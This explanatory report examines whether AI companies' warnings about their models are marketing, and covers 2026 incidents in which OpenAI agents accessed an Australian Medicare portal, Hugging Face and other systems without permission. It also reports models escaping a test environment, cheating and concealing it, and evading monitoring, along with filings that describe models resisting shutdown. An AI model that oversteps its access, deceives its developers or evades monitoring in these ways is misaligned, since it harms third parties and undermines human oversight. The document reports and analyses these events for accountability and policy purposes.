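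In an April article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, *'Safety first' puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf objected that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. This may be the best objection. A tool that raises thousands of alarms is much less impressive if most are wrong. Khlaaf added that withholding the model made Anthropic look responsible while preventing experts from validating its claims.

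### Outside tests and later incidents

Newport concluded that readers should almost entirely discount companies' claims until they have been independently verified. The AI Security Institute soon provided such verification for Mythos Preview, which was the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on an undefended corporate network. That result is hard to reconcile with Newport's suggestion that the model might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks.

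Senator Mark Warner made a more dramatic claim at a hearing on 11 June, saying that, according to an official, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* explains that people on social media presented this as a confirmed breach of the National Security Agency, which had not happened. Warner was not selling the model, but his account is second-hand, and he was arguing for compulsory testing at the time.

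The summer's break-ins make it very hard to argue that the hacking ability was only a marketing claim. They do not confirm all of Anthropic's April warning, because Anthropic had mainly feared criminals, and in these cases nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations.

Some critics treat even the break-ins as publicity. A columnist in the Indian business newspaper Mint argued in September that alarm at the Hugging Face breach gave way to astonishment at what the agents could do, and that AI companies may be counting on this effect before they sell shares. The companies may well have benefited from it. But Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so a planned publicity campaign seems unlikely.

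By the summer, the claim that the warnings were a false alarm no longer held up for the model's basic hacking ability, but there is still doubt about how much danger the model poses to well-defended systems. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* had reported a similar division in April. Security experts agreed that the model's abilities mattered, but not all of them accepted the most alarming claims.

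### Whether danger sells

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, disputed that companies gain from such warnings. gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Defends Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI Risk Warning* (2026) quotes his doubt that telling the government your product is dangerous is "the sales pitch to the corporate world" that critics imagine. He said that large organisations were taking Mythos seriously and that their experts would have preferred not to have another security risk to worry about.

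Other industries seem to have shared Mollick's view of their customers. Cigarette makers disputed the evidence against their products, and nuclear companies, as Kayser-Bril himself notes, always played down the risk of accidents. The State of AI takes a middle position, that danger attracts investors who want to be early but repels purchasing managers whose jobs depend on not choosing a reckless supplier. It cites Newport's report that some investors privately asked AI founders to stop frightening customers.

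But the Mythos warning led banks and regulators to ask for access, so it did create demand. Mollick's argument leaves out the fact that in cybersecurity the dangerous ability is also the useful one. If a model can find holes in a bank's software, the bank wants to use it before a thief does. No customer has a use for a model that resists shutdown or blackmails its user. A warning about such faults therefore mostly does not advertise the product the way a warning about a dangerous skill does, although it may still help the company look honest.

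Companies might instead hope that their warnings lead to favourable rules. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation based on what a model can do, Business Standard reported. Such rules would fall mainly on companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI, but a large company can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small rival and might prefer one national law to many state laws. If Anthropic hoped that its own warnings would bring lenient treatment, they did not. It launched Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the general public, on 9 June, and three days later the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw the model.

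Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that the launch came two months after Anthropic called such models too dangerous to release, and just over a week after the company filed confidentially for a share sale. A sceptic could take the reversal as proof that the warning was marketing, or that the model wasn't ready in April. The facts fit Anthropic's explanation about equally well, because it said in April that it would widen access once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 came with safeguards.

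### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". Within two days 100 million people had seen the posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

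Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. It also quotes his statement that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explains that this was Hubinger's personal estimate, not the company's, and that he later said the risk from current models was low.

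The timing of the warnings invited suspicion because Anthropic had announced on 1 June that it was preparing to go public. The columnist in Mint suggested that AI leaders wanted the talk to bring them a fully subscribed listing. The columnist also said that the people spreading the warnings blamed no particular company, although Coxon had blamed two by name.

His posts are poor advertising in other ways. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged researchers at AI companies to "call for different conditions" and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on some advances, which would have hurt the company about to sell its shares. Coxon also insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", but that is weak evidence, since a marketer would say the same. He made a more useful claim that many executives and senior researchers, none of whom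 he named, choose sensible-sounding words for the press and sound more afraid in private. If this one former employee's account is right, their public warnings understate what they believe, whereas the charge of false alarm implies that they exaggerate.

Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is also hard to explain as marketing, unless candour is the company's brand, which is roughly what some critics say. But if boasts, confessions and denials all count as marketing, no statement can show that a company is sincere, and people can judge it only by its conduct.

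In a second article, *Dear AI Companies*, Newport judges companies by their conduct. He argues that companies which believe their products might destroy humanity are obliged to stop making them and to try to stop everyone else, while companies that don't believe it are spreading anxiety for money. He considers their behavior monstrous in either case. Anthropic has not stopped. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to Coxon that he agreed with him much more than he disagreed. Amodei also published an essay calling for slower development across the industry, and ten days later the company released another model.

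The dilemma omits a belief that Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff, that they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Someone can hold that belief sincerely and keep building, so continuing to build does not prove that they are lying about the danger. The belief is also very convenient for a company, and Newport may be right to condemn anyone who acts on it.

### The prospectus as evidence

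A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company, its directors, the officers who sign and the banks that manage the sale if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact. The State of AI had argued in September that Anthropic had until then been able to talk about existential risk with unusually little consequence, and that this document would be different.

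Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developed without enough safeguards, and that AI progress might outrun its ability to evaluate new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In a draft of the IPO filing that Reuters had seen a month earlier, Anthropic stated that its models might resist shutdown or conceal information, and that a model's awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation" on judging its safety, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

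Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, roughly twice the share in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. The length alone means little. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

The law encourages Anthropic to disclose too many risks rather than too few. Shareholders can sue over a danger the company left out, but they would struggle to show that they lost money because it listed an unnecessary one. Its lawyers therefore had good reason to include extinction even if every executive privately thought it absurd. The filing is strong evidence that the company considered the risk worth disclosing, but weak evidence that anyone there thinks it likely. Hubinger's post carried no comparable liability, but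 he stated his belief as a number, which is more informative than the "could" in the filing.

A statement in a filing is better evidence when it is awkward for the company or when exaggeration would be risky. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It also wrote that a serious incident at any AI company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would damage Anthropic's business. If Anthropic privately believed that fear helps sales, it was telling investors nearly the opposite.

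If warnings of danger help sell shares, a filing written to sell shares should feature them prominently. The blogger Zvi read Anthropic's filing closely and found, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment problems mostly as routine and played the danger down "quite a lot". He thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The founders' letter in the same filing gives the critics some support, however, because the founders boast that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself" and warn in the same sentence that anything so powerful can do ill as well as good.

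Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little in the filing about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Anthropic's legal duty in the filing is to people who buy its shares, so it describes dangers mainly as things that might reduce the shares' value.

UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO* reports that, before the sale, more than 80 researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless for warning of uncontrolled self-improving AI while trying to build it first. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company still raised $81.3 billion and that the shares closed their first day, 19 November, 17% above the offer price. The warnings therefore did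 not ruin the sale, but we can't tell whether they helped, because nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without them.

### What would tell the versions apart

The argument's link between danger and power holds for skills such as hacking but mostly fails for faults. Its premise about gain is true in some cases, including Mythos. Its premise that outsiders cannot check the warnings was nearly right on the day Mythos was announced and wrong within weeks, but only because Anthropic let the AI Security Institute test the model. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had not shared Mythos 5.1 with security bodies outside the United States, including the British institute, CBS News reported. The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

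A company's word should therefore count for little by itself. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to believe the opposite of what the company says.

Independent testers could check a claim about hacking by giving old, new and downloadable models the same complete programs, without hints, and counting both the real flaws they find and their false reports. If the old and downloadable models did about as well as the new ones, Newport would be right and the Mythos announcement would have been largely a false alarm. No such test exists for Hubinger's 10% estimate, which is a judgement about systems nobody has built.

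One test of whether a company's warnings are opportunistic is what it does when they could lose it money. In June, The State of AI predicted that AI companies would quietly drop the word "existential" before selling shares. Anthropic kept the word in its prospectus, though Zvi thought the company had softened its tone. Another test is how a company spends its resources. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, which seems low for a company that fears extinction. But Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that after the summer's incidents, Anthropic froze and rebuilt part of its training infrastructure, which somewhat slowed its own progress.

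Companies' internal messages would be better evidence than any of this. Executives who mocked the danger in private would be guilty of raising a false alarm, and those who believed in it but timed their warnings to suit a launch or a share sale, of opportunism. If executives were more frightened in private than in public, Coxon was right. If the warnings were a distraction, the evidence would be in lobbying records, which would show companies asking for laws against catastrophe while working to weaken laws on discrimination, fraud or deepfakes.

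## Notification of incidents

Notification means telling an affected party or an authority that an incident has happened. A company can choose whether to warn people about what its models might do, but after an incident it has a definite event to report, and someone outside the company may urgently need to know. Journalists often call notification "disclosure", but they also use that word when a company tells the public or its investors.

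Different audiences need to know about an incident for different reasons. The victim has to fix the vulnerability and find out what the intruder took. A regulator can compare incidents at several companies and may have the power to order changes. The public can decide whether to trust the company, and investors can estimate what the incident will cost it. A company may tell one audience well before the others find out. In September 2026, OpenAI told an Australian government agency that one of its models had got into the agency's systems, and the Australian public heard about it two weeks later.

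### The Medicare breach

OpenAI never intended to release the experimental model and was running it without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's description of the task, which was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme.

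There the model found a way into the non-public part of the system. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. Information Age reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records, and that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay caused more anger than the damage. More than three months passed between the breach and the public announcement:

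| Interval | Days | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Breach (18 June) to discovery by OpenAI (11 August) | 54 | Mainly OpenAI; Services Australia, which runs the portal, also missed it |
| Discovery to OpenAI's email (10 September) | 30 | OpenAI |
| Email to the Australian Signals Directorate learning of it (15 September) | 5 | Services Australia, and OpenAI for its choice of address |
| Signals directorate to public announcement (24 September) | 9 | The Australian government |

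The first two intervals add up to the 84 days that TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and others reported. In Australian time, the total is 83 days, because the model gained access early on 19 June.

OpenAI found the breach only because it had begun reviewing old training and test runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff. The Australians had not noticed the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

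The next 30 days are harder to defend. OpenAI told the government that it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts justifies a short delay, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, but after a month of checking the warning was still inaccurate. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, yet in its public apology on 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Anyone at Services Australia who relied on the email would have had less reason to change the credentials.

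OpenAI sent the email to a public address that outside researchers use to report security flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* notes that staff checked the inbox only once a day. The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, and the cybersecurity team found it almost 36 hours later. They began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. Albanese called both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable. His criticism of the manner was fair, because OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" as an outside researcher would, although its own model had already exploited it.

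The government was slow as well. On 23 November it released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They show that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. They also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. The government's delay doesn't excuse OpenAI's month of silence, but officials might still have been slow to pass on an earlier warning.

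### Whether the model hacked anything

The day after the announcement, some security researchers questioned whether there had been a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, an article for the news site The Record, examined archived copies of the portal. The portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also let visitors in automatically as guests, and the site's code directed anyone looking up Medicare statistics to the guest entrance. The code also published internal file paths. The files the model supposedly wrote to the server might have been chart images, which the portal created whenever somebody requested a chart.

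If that account is complete, Albanese set up a taskforce in response to software reading a badly configured website. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term".

OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which ABC News later obtained, supports part of this account. The model needed no private account or password. But according to the email, it also made the server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal program files, and created a test file and read it back. Those actions go well beyond viewing a public page. The portal was poorly protected, and Kwon's description, "not super-sophisticated", seems about right. But neither the portal's owner nor OpenAI had authorised the model's actions, so this was an incident whether or not "hack" is the right word.

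Ministers also understated what had happened elsewhere. Marles said OpenAI's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". In the apology four days later, OpenAI said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI said it had found no access to individual medical records at either agency.

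The taskforce is to review how the government handles AI-related security incidents and advise whether to refer the case to the Australian Federal Police. Albanese promised "legal consequences", while Marles said the government was still working out whether OpenAI had broken any law. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would support such a rule, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon also conceded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI had apparently already started doing this. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that, the previous week, the company had alerted the New South Wales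 government to another hack within 48 hours.

### What reporting laws would have required

California already had a reporting law in force, and OpenAI has its headquarters there. But California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report only a "critical safety incident", which means one of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
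2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

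The Medicare breach almost certainly fits none of these definitions. Nobody was hurt, and although the fourth definition requires no injury, it concerns deception of the developer. OpenAI's account describes a model getting past an Australian agency's restrictions. The law doesn't appear to exclude unreleased models, since its reporting form includes a question about internal use. The obstacle is the law's high threshold for harm. Californian legislators had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025).

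A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due by 26 August. It would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to Services Australia. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so Australians could not have used one to obtain it. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but without names.

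New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for this case. According to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it shortens the deadline to 72 hours and adopts some of California's key definitions. The Medicare breach would therefore probably have fallen outside this law too. Had the law applied, OpenAI would have had until 14 August to report the breach, counting from its discovery. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's financial regulator may pass reports on to other government bodies, so a victim abroad might hear indirectly.

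The European Union's AI Act may reach further. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Fortune (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe cases. Under the accompanying code of practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed to reporting cyber incidents. A break-in at a government portal is plainly a cyber incident, but it is debatable whether this one was serious, since the model reached no personal records. It is also debatable whether a European duty applies to an unreleased model in an Australian system. If the 15-day limit applied, it too would have expired on 26 August.

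| Law | Deadline | Would it cover the Medicare breach? | Date due if it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Almost certainly not | 26 August |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Probably not | 14 August |
| EU, AI Act | 15 days; 2 days for the most severe cases | Unclear | 26 August |

A deadline that runs from discovery also does nothing about the first 54 days. It may discourage companies from looking for incidents, because searching is expensive and a company that never finds an incident never has to report one. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A company that searched less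 might have had fewer incidents to report. Anthropic, which had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts, told the same hearing that it knew of no similar incidents involving Australian government websites. A law could address this problem by requiring developers to keep records of their agents' activity, search them regularly, and then report any incidents they find by a deadline.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

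A reporting duty also depends on companies obeying it. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the European authorities have admitted that OpenAI did not file the report on this incident that the AI Act required. That suggests the authorities believe the duty can cover models still in testing, which some lawyers doubt.

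OpenAI did report another incident. Its agents had been posting since mid-May on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective counted roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline or reported the incident only after the news coverage.

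OpenAI had known about the takeover for weeks when the public learned of it from Reuters and the researchers. The company said it had not announced the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Reports of similar incidents are still needed to work out how often such misbehaviour happens, even if they may add little for an engineer who wants to know what kinds are possible.

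Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI promised to publish a framework and then began releasing cases in batches. It published six in mid-September, and by 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

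OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations, but its published list of cases is much shorter. One case can affect several organisations and OpenAI's review is unfinished, so the gap doesn't prove that it is hiding cases. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and Fortune noted in September that no American law required it to disclose such incidents. Readers therefore can't use the list to work out how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, or to compare OpenAI with a rival that publishes less.

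A good reason to tell the victim before the public is that announcing an open security hole could lead other people to exploit it. This justifies waiting until the victim has closed the hole or taken the system offline, as had happened with the Medicare portal by 25 September. Wanting to avoid more bad publicity is not a good reason for a company to keep quiet about a wiki takeover for weeks.

### Telling investors

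The duty to warn investors, which shaped Anthropic's prospectus, also applies to the regular filings of companies registered with the SEC. These companies must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, so harm to other people counts only if it could also cost the company money. Unlike reports to California's emergency office, these filings are public.

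Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) tested how much of the harm from AI is captured in companies' filings to investors. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks mentioned in the filings into 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare what a company told investors before and after the event.

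In half of these incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. In 44.5%, it disclosed the risk both before and after, and in only 5.2%, it added the risk afterwards. Only 1% of incidents led the company to make a revision specific to the incident in its filings, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which a system broke down, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents that harmed society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and its parent company Alphabet had mentioned that kind of risk in its filings. But when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, the filings mentioned no such risk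 before or after.

The 44.5% figure probably overstates how well companies disclosed these risks. A filing counted as disclosing a risk if it named the general type, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. An investor who reads that AI "may produce errors" learns nothing about any particular error. The 50% figure, the share of incidents that companies never covered, depends on how finely the risks are divided. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts as coverage.

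Allmendinger and colleagues see two remedies. Regulators could require companies to disclose harm to others whether or not it affects profits, a principle known as double materiality. Or public authorities could hold companies accountable for the harm, so that it becomes a financial risk and companies have to tell investors about it. The second remedy would matter in a case like the Medicare breach, an intrusion into a statistics portal that did little direct damage to OpenAI. If Australia prosecutes the company, or turns against the large data centre outside Sydney in which it is involved, investors will have a reason to care about the breach.

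## Inquiries, prosecutors and lawsuits in the United States

In 2026 American legislators, prosecutors and campaigners with very different powers tried to hold OpenAI accountable for what its agents had done. Some could only send letters, issue invitations or make public demands, which a company can ignore with no consequence beyond bad publicity. Others could use subpoenas or similar legal demands for evidence, and a company that ignores one can end up before a judge. Anyone with the right to sue can seek to punish the company by making it pay or change its conduct, but in these cases only a court could order that.

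| Date in 2026 | Official act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT | Seeks punishment |
| August | A coalition of states tells OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach | Asks |
| 10 August | House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic | Asks |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI | Compels |
| 9 September | Senator Hawley sends OpenAI 16 questions | Asks |
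| Late September | California subpoenas OpenAI | Compels |
| 28 September | Florida asks a court to bar new OpenAI models without outside approval | Seeks a court order |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | Asks |
| 14 October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sends demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Compels |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Seeks punishment |

### Letters and a hearing

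The two August letters from House Democrats carried 51 signatures. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signers asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents and whether models had evaded its safety controls, and asked Anthropic what it had changed since its own breaches. The signers were in the minority, so they could not issue subpoenas.

Public Citizen and dozens of other groups had already asked Congress to investigate. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* doubted that a Republican Congress would act on a request from mostly liberal organisations. About six weeks later, Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he wanted internal communications, technical details and the reasoning behind executives'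 decisions by 1 October. He also complained that OpenAI had given the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research too little to work with.

Two Democratic senators wrote separately. Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate, CNA reported. Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information so they could assess its models themselves, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI responded to Hawley and Van Hollen by pointing to the technical report it had already published. Hawley's deadline passed, and neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published any answers.

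Hawley invited Altman to the hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes testimony from five witnesses. Chris Painter of METR said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a larger effort to cheat and conceal it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned that models are gaining abilities faster than researchers are improving the tools to monitor them. When a senator asked how long until AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen partly unintelligible reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies handing the development of new AI systems over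 to existing ones.

The fourth witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, talked about misuse, although the hearing's stated subject was agents that attack somebody without being asked. He described a case in which an AI system had directed an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and had rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

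The senators split over China, though not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both feared that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, found it implausible that a government which tightly restricts the internet would let autonomous agents operate unchecked. Those restrictions are a good reason to expect China to control how people use agents, but a weaker reason to expect it to slow their development. The fear of falling behind is mostly an objection to a pause, whereas Hawley was proposing that companies pay for damage their AI causes. This would make careless testing more expensive without forbidding anyone to build a model.

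### Subpoenas

In August a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI to cease and desist from the tests behind the breach until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The demand had no legal force. Alabama, acting on its own, then subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

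Some members of the coalition misdescribed the event. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI never launched the model that did most of the hacking. The mistake matters legally because some of the law that might apply concerns products a company has put on the market.

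California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and served a subpoena later that month. He had already signed a binding agreement when he cleared the company's corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta was also one of more than 20 attorneys general who called on Congress to regulate large AI models urgently, ITWeb reported. Several of them meanwhile continued to use their existing powers.

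The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing Axios, reports that the agency wanted marketing materials and records of security incidents and safeguards, and planned to seek testimony from both companies' top executives. The FTC could use the documents to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew.

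### The LASST suit and the problem of intent

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit with no connection to the breach, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, in what was apparently the first lawsuit over it. LASST has not been hacked, as far as it knows, and it seeks no damages, only an order to keep OpenAI's technology out of other people's systems. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided "somebody" had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy the company. OpenAI called the breach serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

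LASST relies on California's computer-access law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes somebody else to access it. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor and the fifth witness at the Senate hearing, explained that agents make such laws hard to apply because criminal statutes traditionally depend on proving what a person intended. LASST's suit is civil, but the word "knowingly" raises a similar problem. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and some wrote that they probably shouldn't. But an agent can't be a defendant, and OpenAI's staff did not know at the time that the agents were there.

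LASST cites a section of California's Civil Code that took effect on 1 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the section, which bars a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The section removes that defence but does not prove knowledge on the part of anyone at OpenAI. It also applies to AI alleged to have harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI will presumably point out that the plaintiff here is LASST, not Hugging Face.

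LASST therefore also needs to show what OpenAI knew beforehand. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI's own technical report partly supports this, since staff resumed testing after finding signs of a serious compromise. But staff could have known that agents were misusing OpenAI's internal services without knowing that the agents would break into another company. LASST's case may depend on whether a court thinks that continuing despite those signs amounts to "knowingly" causing the break-in.

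Whitmer said the same law would apply to other AI companies' incidents. The law looks harder to apply to Anthropic's three break-ins, because those models were online only by mistake.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Ohm told senators that existing state law offers other routes, including negligence and product liability. Negligence fits the Hugging Face breach best because it does not require intent. A plaintiff must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. OpenAI had ignored or misread warnings and left its research agents without the monitoring it uses for its products.

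Negligence depends on what a reasonable company should have foreseen, so the AI industry's public warnings would weaken any defence by OpenAI that nobody foresaw an attack on another company. Hawthorne (2026), writing for Law360, notes that leaders of AI companies have said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions, and that third parties may be harmed. Even if such warnings are marketing, a company that has issued them will find it hard to argue that it could not have imagined the danger.

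OpenAI might also argue that Hugging Face shares the blame. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and found two flaws in its own dataset-processing software, one that exposed credentials and another that let an intruder run code, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger obstacle is that the company with the clearest claim doesn't want to sue, and it would probably not have recovered much for the known damage.

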